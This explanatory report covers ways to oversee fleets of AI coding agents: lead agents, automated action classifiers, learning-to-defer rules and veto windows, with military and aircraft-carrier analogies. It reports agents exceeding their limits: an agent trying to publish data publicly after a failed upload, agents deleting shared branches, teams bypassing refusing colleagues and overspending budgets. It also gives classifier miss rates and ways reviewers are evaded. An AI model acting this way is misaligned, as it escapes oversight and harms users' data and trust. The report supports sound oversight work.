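The work was also unlikely to do much harm. Each agent ran in its own isolated environment without internet access, and a program called a classifier checked whether each command and file edit was allowed before it ran. When a company's agents change customer records, no program can prove that a change is what the customer wanted. Those agents will probably have more questions that only a person can answer, and a lead with 999 helpers would be poorly suited to handling them all.

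### When a lead helps

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested leads where agents had more reason to interfere with each other. Each agent worked for a different simulated user, and the users' requests competed for scarce resources. For comparison, a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. Teams without a lead did worse than the coordinator in all four settings.

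In one setting, between four and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget that couldn't cover them all. Teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. For the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Many agents never acted. In Sonnet 5 teams, the share that did fell from 66% with four agents to 10% with 16.

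In every version that Paliskara and colleagues tried, teams with a lead beat teams without one at every size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points of the best possible value. The lead had no jobs of its own and had to divide the budget early. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. A lead that ranked jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with 16.

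The experiment can't show that smaller groups would have solved the problem, even though team sizes of four and eight are near FEMA's range and 16 is far outside it. The researchers used different scenarios for each team size and didn't add a second tier of leads to the larger teams.

The second setting was a software release. Four agents each had to fix a fault and get the fix into the release within 105 minutes, but they shared the machines that test the code. The hardest version had only one test machine, and the four fixes needed 130 minutes of testing, so one had to be left out. Results give the value of each release as a share of the value of the best feasible one.

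| Arrangement, hardest version | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team without a lead | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team with a lead, a priority order and the last fix dropped | 95% | 96% |
| One coordinator for all users | 79% | 79% |

The unguided lead made things worse. When everyone knew the release manager's order of priorities and the lead began by dropping the last fix, the team did better than the coordinator. Even then the lead wasn't necessary, since Opus 5 agents that knew the order reached 97% without one, and Sonnet 5 agents that were also told to drop the last fix reached 95%. Paliskara and colleagues ran these guided versions only about five times per scenario, so small differences between them mean little, but the difference between 38% and 95% is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

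In ICS terms, having objectives helped more than having a commander. A division supervisor, likewise, can settle requests because the plan sets out what matters most. A company that appoints a lead agent without ranking its goals may only have added another agent with no basis for deciding.

In a third setting, agents placed a shared food order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong. Allowing only a lead to complete the order rescued 47% of the failed Opus 5 cases, compared with 46% for rerunning them unchanged. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73%. The request had nearly always been sent, but the agent placing the order often hadn't seen it yet, and routing messages to a lead doesn't fix that if the lead acts before reading them.

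In the last setting, a fully booked clinic, Paliskara and colleagues improved the teams by giving them better instructions, without adding a lead. They told each agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from relatives and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5. Many of the earlier failures had come from agents that offered a later appointment or another alternative, so a supervisor would mostly have been correcting a mistake that clear instructions could prevent.

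### What an AI supervisor needs besides a place in the chain

A lead may also lack the power to enforce its decisions. *Global Coherence* (2026) tested a team with a shared limit of 20 uses of a software tool. The ordinary team exceeded the limit in all five runs, and a team that could see the exact running total exceeded it in four of five. The violations stopped when a guard program refused any use after the twentieth, and also when each role had a fixed quota. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a lead in charge of a budget should be able to refuse spending, since telling the other agents how much remains may not stop them.

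Dividing a task among agents can also make the outcome less safe. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 business tasks. The teams, which included managers and specialists, were better at reaching business goals but worse at following the ethical guidelines that the models' developer had trained them on. Agents working on a narrow part of a task overlooked limits that applied to the whole. When some agents refused to help with a questionable proposal, others stopped emailing them and continued without them.

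A chain of command for agents should treat a refusal of that kind as a warning. An AI supervisor shouldn't be able to give the refused task to a more willing agent without telling a person. However, Shen and colleagues compared teams to single agents, so their main result doesn't show that a hierarchy is worse than a team without one.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a duty to escalate would fix the problem. A manager agent divided a programming job among eight coding agents, which had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to find at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but it couldn't do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases found was 59 percentage points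 lower for the team's software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two less capable models and five points or less with the two weakest.

In one version, every coding agent had to report any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do. This ordinary chain of command didn't reliably close the gap, probably in part because the agents seldom had anything to report. The ordinary team noticed in only about 27% of runs, averaged over the five models, that its software was missing patients. Each agent tested its own part, and often nobody ran the whole program on real patient data.

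Teams did much better when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for testing the finished software and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, it was also the most reliable remedy, though it closed only part of the gap for one model.

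All nine agents in a team ran on the same model, so the safety lead was no more capable than the others. Srinivasan and colleagues found that much of the safety lead's benefit on the sepsis task was associated with more testing, more discovered failures and more attempts to fix them. This is a correlation, because they randomized the team structures but not the behaviours. Still, it suggests that the other agents could have found the problem if checking the whole system had been their job.

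ICS has a similar role, the safety officer, who reports directly to the incident commander and can stop a dangerous action anywhere on the fire without going through the division supervisors. For the engineer with 100 agents, the equivalent would be one agent that reports directly to the engineer, checks how the other agents' changes affect each other, and can block harmful ones, such as deleting a table that a sales report still needs.

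## Third view: software settles routine requests and people decide the exceptions

An agent that can block other agents' harmful changes could also take over most of the engineer's approvals. People would then decide only the cases it doesn't settle.

Two large AI developers have built this approach into their coding agents. Anthropic launched *auto mode* for Claude Code on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and OpenAI released *Auto-review* for Codex a month later. New Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode since August. From version 2.1.283, new sessions on every plan do, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

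### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the fixed order in which Claude Code checks each action. Claude Code first looks for a rule that the user or their company has written for that kind of action, such as always allowing one test command. If no rule applies, the action runs immediately if it only reads something or edits files in the project's folder, apart from a few protected files. Everything else goes to a separate AI model, the *classifier*. That includes most shell commands (typed instructions that run programs), requests to websites and changes outside the project. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the classifier.

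The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for leaving these out. The explanations could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and so could text in the results that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. Including them also made the classifier worse at catching agents that went too far. But without them, the classifier can't check where the agent got its facts. If an agent has searched the code and found that nothing reads from the old table, the classifier receives the deletion command without that finding.

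The classifier judges each action in up to two passes. The first is a quick yes or no that errs towards blocking, and it flags 8.5% of harmless actions. Only flagged actions get a second pass, in which the model reasons before it answers. In Anthropic's tests, the second pass cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

### What auto mode blocks

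Auto mode is meant to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. By default, the classifier blocks agents from bulk-deleting cloud files, changing live systems, overwriting shared code history, sending sensitive data to outside services and approving their own code changes.

A user can lift most of these blocks by asking for the specific action, so the classifier often has to decide whether they have. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Users can also forbid an action by telling the agent, for example, not to publish its changes. But Claude Code may lose that instruction when it shortens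 a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve data exfiltration (sending code or secrets somewhere external), even when the user requests it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users who want to do it must leave auto mode or run the command themselves, and companies can add other forbidden categories. In one case inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

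### When a block reaches a person

Most blocks go back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue, so after a wrongful block the agent usually just has to try once more. If every block were escalated, wrongly blocking even 0.4% of 6,000 actions an hour would send the engineer 24 requests an hour, more than they can handle.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

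This safeguard needs a user who is there to answer. Anthropic originally described ending an unattended run when it reached either limit. According to its later documentation, if nobody answers, the default is that the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. An agent working overnight could therefore collect 20 blocks, a fairly clear sign of trouble, without anyone hearing about it until morning. A company that runs agents this way should have its own software report repeated blocks to a named person.

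The agent may also learn little from a block. Auto mode originally gave a reason for each block, which helps agents in Brandwine's experience at Amazon. Since version 2.1.208, the agent in most sessions receives only a fixed phrase saying that the classifier blocked the action.

Claude Code's auto mode has to handle delegation separately. When one Claude agent assigns work to another, a classifier watching only the second agent would mistake the first agent's instructions for the user's. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, checks each of its actions, and reviews the whole history at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the first agent still gets the results, with a warning attached. An AI supervisor in a chain of command would need the same checks, because otherwise it could authorise things that no person had asked for.

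A classifier can't settle questions about intent, such as which time zone the company wants in its sales report. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. This shortens the engineer's queue, partly because agents guess instead of asking.

### Auto-review and OpenAI's monitor

Codex relies more on a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where the agent can edit certain files and run commands but normally can't reach the internet. A reviewer judges an action only when the agent asks to do something outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is another Codex agent, and it receives more information than Anthropic's classifier, including command results and the agent's visible messages. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could therefore check whether a report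 still reads from the old table, but the agent or an attacker also has more chances to mislead the reviewer.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 agent actions from inside OpenAI. The agents carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. If the engineer's 100 agents took 6,000 actions an hour in the same proportions, the engineer would get 432 approval requests an hour with the sandbox alone and about two with the reviewer added. The proportions depend heavily on the work and on the limits of the sandbox, but even ten times as many requests, about 20 an hour, would be close to what one engineer can handle.

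Auto-review ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can let the agent retry one exact action once, but the reviewer can still refuse it if company policy doesn't allow an exception.

OpenAI also runs a monitor that reads what its internal coding agents have done. It covers 99.9% of this traffic, and OpenAI sends the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and sent about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity to OpenAI's safety and security staff. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read carefully. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity. But half an hour is too late to stop an agent from deleting a table, so a monitor like this can't replace a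 check before the action.

### Deciding when to ask

The theory behind this view is called *learning to defer*. A system has a model and a person, and it learns which of them should decide each case. In the standard version, described by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, training minimises the number of cases in which whoever decided was wrong. For agents, some mistakes cost far more than others and the person's time is scarce, so a more useful rule is to escalate when

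M > H + a,

where M is the expected cost of leaving the decision to the machine, H is the expected cost if the person decides, and a is a price for the attention used.

In the earlier example of a table deletion with a 0.1% chance of a $100,000 mistake, M is $100 if the software allows the deletion and H is $20 if the engineer decides. Asking the engineer is therefore worthwhile if their attention costs less than $80.

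Each request takes three minutes of the engineer's time, which costs $5, and also keeps agents waiting. In the simple queue described earlier, the average number of open requests is λ/(μ − λ). Its derivative with respect to λ, μ/(μ − λ)², is the total waiting time that one more request adds, both for the agent that asked and for those it delays. The table uses an assumed cost of $10 for each hour an agent waits.

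| Requests an hour | Waiting added by one more | Price of asking | Ask about the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 hours | $7 | Yes |
| 18 | 5 hours | $55 | Yes |
| 19 | 20 hours | $205 | No |

At 19 requests an hour, the software should decide alone, even though the deletion is no safer than before. But it can refuse the deletion. If keeping the old table for another week costs $10, refusing is cheaper than asking the engineer, even on a quiet day. This helps explain why both products have the reviewer refuse doubtful actions and call a person only when refusals pile up. Their limits are fixed, though, so three blocks in a row bring a Claude Code session back to the user whether that user has one session open or 100.

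The rule also depends on the software accurately estimating its chance of being wrong. If it estimated the chance of a mistake at 0.001% instead of 0.1%, M would be $1 and it would never send the request to the engineer, even when the engineer had nothing else to do.

### Experts who have limits and get tired

A company with several engineers must also decide which of them gets each case. DeCCaF, the method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), trains one model to assess cases and another to predict the experts' errors, and weights mistakes by their seriousness. It then assigns cases within a limit on each expert's workload.

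Such limits change which person should get each case. Suppose one engineer misses 10% of mistakes and another misses 30%, and each has time for one more case. The software has two cases to assign, with expected costs of $1,000 and $200 if nobody checks them. Both would go to the better engineer if time were unlimited, but since each engineer can take only one, the better engineer should take the $1,000 case. That leaves a total expected cost of $160. Giving them the $200 case instead, perhaps because it arrived first, would leave $320.

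DeCCaF was tested on a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and 1.1% of them were fraudulent. Software that accepted every application would be right 98.9% of the time and catch no fraud, so the method measures the cost of errors instead of their number. Agents' actions are similar in that nearly all are harmless.

FALCON, the method developed by Zhang and colleagues, models a person's accuracy as changing through the day instead of staying constant. Accuracy in the model rises briefly as the person warms up, then falls as cases accumulate. Each case brings that fall closer, so the software must consider whether asking now will make the person less reliable on a harder case later. During training, a penalty for asking grows whenever the person receives more than their set share of cases. This penalty works much like the weight that the rule above gives to a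 person's attention.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, scoring each method by its accuracy averaged over every possible division of the work between software and person. On photographs of everyday objects, FALCON scored 74.0% and the best older method scored 71.0%. On slides of colon tissue, the scores were 84.1% and 83.2%. The researchers also used the photographs to train the methods for particular patterns of fatigue. FALCON led by 5.0 points when the person tired quickly and by 0.8 points when the person stayed accurate.

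The people in these tests were simulated. In one test, Zhang and colleagues copied a decline measured in real radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and FALCON still did best. But their simulated person was as likely to misjudge an easy image as a hard one, while the cases that agents escalate will mostly be hard. The results are a good reason to count how many decisions an engineer has already made before sending another, but they don't show where to set the limit.

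### Harm that the reviewer can't see

An automated reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent, especially if the same developer made both. Auto mode's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, so one Claude model is checking another. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used Claude models to grade reviews written by Claude models, and lists this as a weakness because language models can favour outputs like their own.

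A company could instead use a reviewer built on another developer's model. That helps if the two models make different mistakes, but a weaker reviewer could cancel the benefit. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both noticing risk and working out what the user wanted. Changing the model also doesn't help the reviewer catch harm that is missing from the text it reads.

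*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such harm. An agent runs a standard command to remove old build files and recompile a program. In one project the command deletes only the build files, but in another it calls a script that also deletes the source code. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

Their remedy, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the agent's environment. A reviewer then reads a short report of which files changed and what the command tried to contact. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks with harm hidden in a program the agent had to run. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code.

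The comparison ran auto mode with a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these figures don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. Both methods used the same two models, though, so the comparison between them is fair. A separate test shows that stricter review wouldn't have been enough. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the same tasks without the report, but only 1.0% with it. The method is limited in practice because restoring a copy can't recall an email or bring back a table on another server.

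Some actions never reach the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the risk wasn't. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. But an engineer who gives brief instructions to 100 agents will probably write some requests like them.

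### Checking what the reviewer allowed

People find out about a wrongful block when an agent gets stuck or a user complains. Under this view, they don't see a dangerous action that the reviewer confidently allows, because it looks like any other allowed action and people are sent only the requests that the reviewer marks as uncertain.

The natural remedy is for people to audit a random sample of the allowed actions, but this takes a lot of time. If one allowed action in 1,000 is dangerous, an auditor has to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous action. At three minutes per check, the audit takes about 150 hours.

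The auditor can save time by looking where mistakes are more common. In Anthropic's tests, the first pass missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and the two passes together missed 17%, so about 60% of the misses were actions that the first pass had flagged and the second had released. Only about 8% of harmless actions were flagged and then released. Sampling from the released actions should find mistakes roughly seven times as often as sampling from everything the classifier allowed, which would reduce the 150 hours to about 20. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 52 dangerous actions, and the method requires a record of what the first pass flagged. Some audits should still cover the remaining actions, including file edits that skip the classifier, to find what the first pass misses.

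Auditors also need records to read, and Codex keeps the transcripts of Auto-review sessions by default. OpenAI suggests having Codex analyse them before changing any rules. That is a sensible way to find needless reviews, but a person or a different model should check the transcripts for dangerous approvals, since another Codex agent might accept the same bad reasons.

### Who tests the reviewer

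Most of the favourable evidence comes from the companies that make these products. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far, but these were synthetic cases that OpenAI had made. Anthropic ran the comparison in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is encouraging, but a model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

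Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, looked for attacks that would get past the classifier, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of its 720 attempts worked against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode or any other safeguard, so this test shows almost nothing about what the classifier adds.

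Auto mode's miss rate varies enormously with the actions in the test.

| Dangerous actions tested | Tester | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements | Apollo Research, for Anthropic | 7% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Anthropic | 17% |
| Actions after ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

The tests also used different versions of the classifier, so the table can't be used to rank the testers. Even the 17% rate measured for real actions is imprecise, because with only 52 cases it is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%.

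A company should therefore test the reviewer on the company's own work before relying on it. It could replay several hundred past actions, including every known mistake, and have someone who didn't choose the product judge the results. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the engineer should decide whether to delete the old table even if the reviewer passes the test.

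## Fourth view: authority is granted in advance and people step in by veto

An approver, a supervisor and an automated reviewer all judge an action when an agent is about to take it. The engineer could make most of those judgments beforehand by writing down what the agents should achieve and what they may not touch. The agents then act within those limits without asking, and the engineer steps in only to stop an action.

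The case for this is that after an hour in the old database, an agent has more information about it than an engineer who has three minutes to catch up while the agent waits. The engineer knows what the business wants and which risks it accepts, but this changes slowly enough to write down. A hundred agents can then read the same page of instructions, which is more agents than one engineer could answer individually.

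### Mission command

Armies have worked on this problem for two centuries. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces its approach to reforms in Prussia after Napoleon's victory at Jena. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that commanders who kept intervening took over other people's work until they had more than they could do. The manual adds that no one person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or can keep up with them all.

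Under *mission command*, the commander therefore tells subordinates what to achieve and leaves the method to them. The central part of the order is the *commander's intent*, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation it should produce. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. In April 1864, for example, General Grant told General Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources, but left the campaign plan to Sherman. Grant asked to see the plan early so he could check that Sherman had understood.

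Subordinates follow their orders until the orders no longer fit the situation. If they have time, they tell the commander what they propose to do. If they can't reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must act on their own judgement. If they can't decide whether to ask or act, the Army's rule is to act, provided the action serves the commander's intent. The manager of the Fukushima nuclear plant went further in 2011, when he kept cooling a reactor with seawater after head office had told him to stop.

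The commander still keeps some decisions, checks on subordinates and remains accountable for what they do. Control is tighter when many units have to move together, as in the landing phase of an air assault, and looser in a pursuit.

Even the U.S. Army, which wrote the manual on mission command, finds it difficult to practise. In the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, the head of its training command, said many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere" because practice differed so much from theory. If a company adds a new approval after every mishap, its agents will have to reconcile an instruction to use their judgement with a growing list of exceptions, although they won't become cynical in the same way soldiers do.

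### Command by negation

The US Navy has a related practice called *command by negation*. The commander of a group of ships puts subordinates in charge of particular jobs, such as air defence or hunting submarines. These subordinates announce what they intend to do and proceed unless the commander objects. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Give Commanders Authority* says the Navy's doctrine for such groups is designed to allow this, and argues that captains should be able to act with little or no guidance from headquarters, especially once fighting starts.

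Under mission command, a commander may learn of a decision only after it has been carried out. Command by negation lets them stop it beforehand, but only if the announcement reaches them in time.

### Who can stop work on an aircraft carrier

People often cite *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) for the idea that decisions on aircraft carriers move to whoever has the relevant knowledge, whatever their rank. The study of US Navy carriers partly supports this. The ships have a steep formal hierarchy, but crews usually ran flight operations as if the organization were fairly "flat". Officers from different units planned the next day's flights by arguing with each other, and a superior settled the matter by direct order only in the rare case of an impasse.

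Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to halt operations immediately, without asking anyone, if something was wrong. Superiors might criticise the decision later, but they didn't punish a sailor for being wrong and often publicly congratulated one who was right. Authority to stop work is much safer to hand out than authority to launch an aircraft, so the study is better evidence for giving many people a veto than for letting each of them act alone.

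Many people also listened for mistakes. As many as a dozen could be monitoring the settings of the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft. On one carrier, crews had set the gear about a million times over 250,000 landings, and the Navy had no record of a wrong setting that caused the loss of an aircraft.

This took constant training. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks, Rochlin and colleagues saw greater risks to the crew and equipment. They hadn't compared carriers with and without the right to stop work, so they couldn't tell how much of the safety record that right explained. *Organizing for Reliability* also cautions that the early studies of such organisations covered units that may not represent the whole. The carrier's navigation bridge, for example, worked under more formal rules than its flight deck.

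### A standing order for 100 agents

The engineer could combine these practices in a written order like this one.

| Part of the order | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Make the sales database cheaper to run without losing records that anyone still needs. Sales figures must match those of the accounts department. |
| Limits | Each agent may spend $20 a day on computing, and all 100 together may spend $1,000. No agent has access to payroll. |
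| Always ask a person | Permanent deletions, payments, publication, and changes to the agents' own permissions. |
| Give ten minutes' notice | Reversible changes that could affect others, such as moving a table to an archive. |
| Act freely | Everything else inside the limits. |

With the statement of purpose, an agent that doesn't know which time zone to use for the sales report can look up what the accounts department uses instead of asking a person. The order doesn't settle whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount, so an agent still has to ask a person about that. But the engineer can then add the answer to the order so that no other agent has to ask. The robotaxi company Waymo has used a fleet-wide instruction in a similar way.

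Software should enforce the limits, because agents can misread or lose a written instruction. The shared limit matters too, because 100 agents that each keep to $20 a day could together spend $2,000 a day. The *Global Coherence* experiment found that agents may overspend a shared budget even when they can see the running total.

An agent in doubt should usually choose a step that someone can reverse, or ask and work on something else. A company shouldn't copy the Army's rule to act when in doubt, because soldiers may lose an opportunity within minutes, while an agent that archives a table this afternoon instead of this morning loses almost nothing.

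The Army also gives more freedom to subordinates who have shown they are competent. The engineer could likewise raise an agent's limits as it builds a good record. A new model should start again with lower limits, because the record belongs to the old one.

### The veto on Sheridan and Verplank's scale

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea work, divided automation into ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) published the best-known version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

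| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
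| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

An approval gate is level 5 and a veto window is level 6. The agent may propose the same action to the same person in both, but if that person doesn't respond, the agent waits at level 5 and proceeds at level 6.

One agent can work at several levels of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues divided work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, because a designer can automate each to a different degree. The engineer might let an agent search old records without telling anyone, but require ten minutes' notice before it archives a table and approval before it deletes one.

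### Ten minutes to object

Suppose an agent announces at 14:00 that it will move the old orders table to the archive at 14:10, because no program has read the table for 60 days. Anyone can restore the table with one command for the next 30 days. The agent sends the notice to the engineer and to every person and agent whose work has used the table in the past year.

At 14:04 another agent objects that it needs the table next week for a quarterly report, a use that the 60-day search had missed. The move stops, and the engineer decides what to do. If nobody had objected, the agent would have checked once more at 14:10, moved the table and recorded who had received the notice.

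The engineer shouldn't read every notice like this, because mistakes that anyone can reverse rarely do enough harm to justify three minutes of the engineer's time. The agent responsible for the quarterly report knows more about the table and can check the notice with less effort. It needs only the authority to stop the move, as on the carrier's flight deck.

Some notices will still need the engineer's judgement, and a busy engineer is a serious problem for those. In the simple queue described earlier, the chance that a notice is still undecided after t hours is e^(−(μ − λ)t). The table assumes the engineer can handle 20 notices an hour and takes them in order.

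| Notices an hour | Still undecided after ten minutes | Window needed to decide 95% in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 18 minutes |
| 18 | 72% | 90 minutes |
| 19 | 85% | 3 hours |

Overload is harder to notice with a veto than with an approval gate, because the agents carry on instead of waiting and the work appears to be going well, even though nobody has checked most of it. The software should therefore record whether anyone opened each notice before its time ran out. When too many notices expire unread, it should lengthen the window or hold back new actions.

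### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6.

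During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified it as a missile coming straight at the battery. The Tornado's electronic identification system had probably lost power, so it didn't respond when the battery checked whether the aircraft was friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

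According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, so this was at least partly a failure of approval. The loss of a US Navy F-18 about a week later is a clearer test of the veto. After the Tornado incident, commanders had left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile found no ballistic missile in the area it searched and hit the F-18.

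An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, didn't consider the Patriot a failure overall. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But the system was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust it, which suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. The Patriots shot down two of these aircraft, an error in only about one sortie in 20,000, but those two were among only 11 targets the Patriots engaged. An automated reviewer for agents has a similar problem, since it can be right about nearly every harmless action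 and still block many of them. The board recommended giving operators more control.

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Army bought and developed the software. Operators and pilots already knew that the Patriot often misidentified aircraft, but the developers didn't test whether crews could cope with such errors until it was too late to change the basic design. The crew's veto was partly a substitute for fixing known faults. A company could easily do the same by sending an engineer a stream of dubious notices instead of correcting the agents that write them.

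### What a veto needs

A person can use a veto only if they have enough time to notice the problem, understand it and respond. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A ten-minute window is much better, but an engineer in a half-hour meeting could still miss it. The window should be open while someone is available to object, so an agent that posts a notice at midnight may have to wait until morning to act unless a colleague is on duty.

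They also need information that doesn't come only from the system they are checking. When the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was flying. The battery also lacked the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. For the old orders table, the notice should include a record of who has read the table, taken directly from the database rather than from the agent's summary.

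A system needs to show accurate information clearly to the person deciding, not just store it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a US warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. They had reported that it was descending like an attacking aircraft, although the ship's computer had correct data showing that it was climbing. *Machine Failing* describes how the display didn't show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare readings themselves. People made the decision to fire, so greater human control alone wouldn't have prevented the shootdown. Similarly, an engineer with ten minutes to decide needs to see immediately which programs will lose access to the table.

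Finally, people need practice in refusing. Before 2003, Patriot training concentrated on routine drills, and the Army had reduced both the length of training and the experience of its crews. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. An engineer who has let 500 harmless notices pass has had no practice in stopping one. Occasional false notices that ought to be stopped would provide that practice, especially unusual ones that a checklist wouldn't catch. These exercises should use the real stop button, so that the company also finds out whether the agents stop.

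Suppose the engineer pauses all 100 agents during an outage, and 40 notices expire before the pause ends. If the agents then carry out all 40 actions at once, ending the pause is much like the order to bring the launchers to ready in the F-18 incident. Each notice should get a new ten minutes after the pause, and the button that ends the pause should show what will happen next.

### Which acts to authorise in advance

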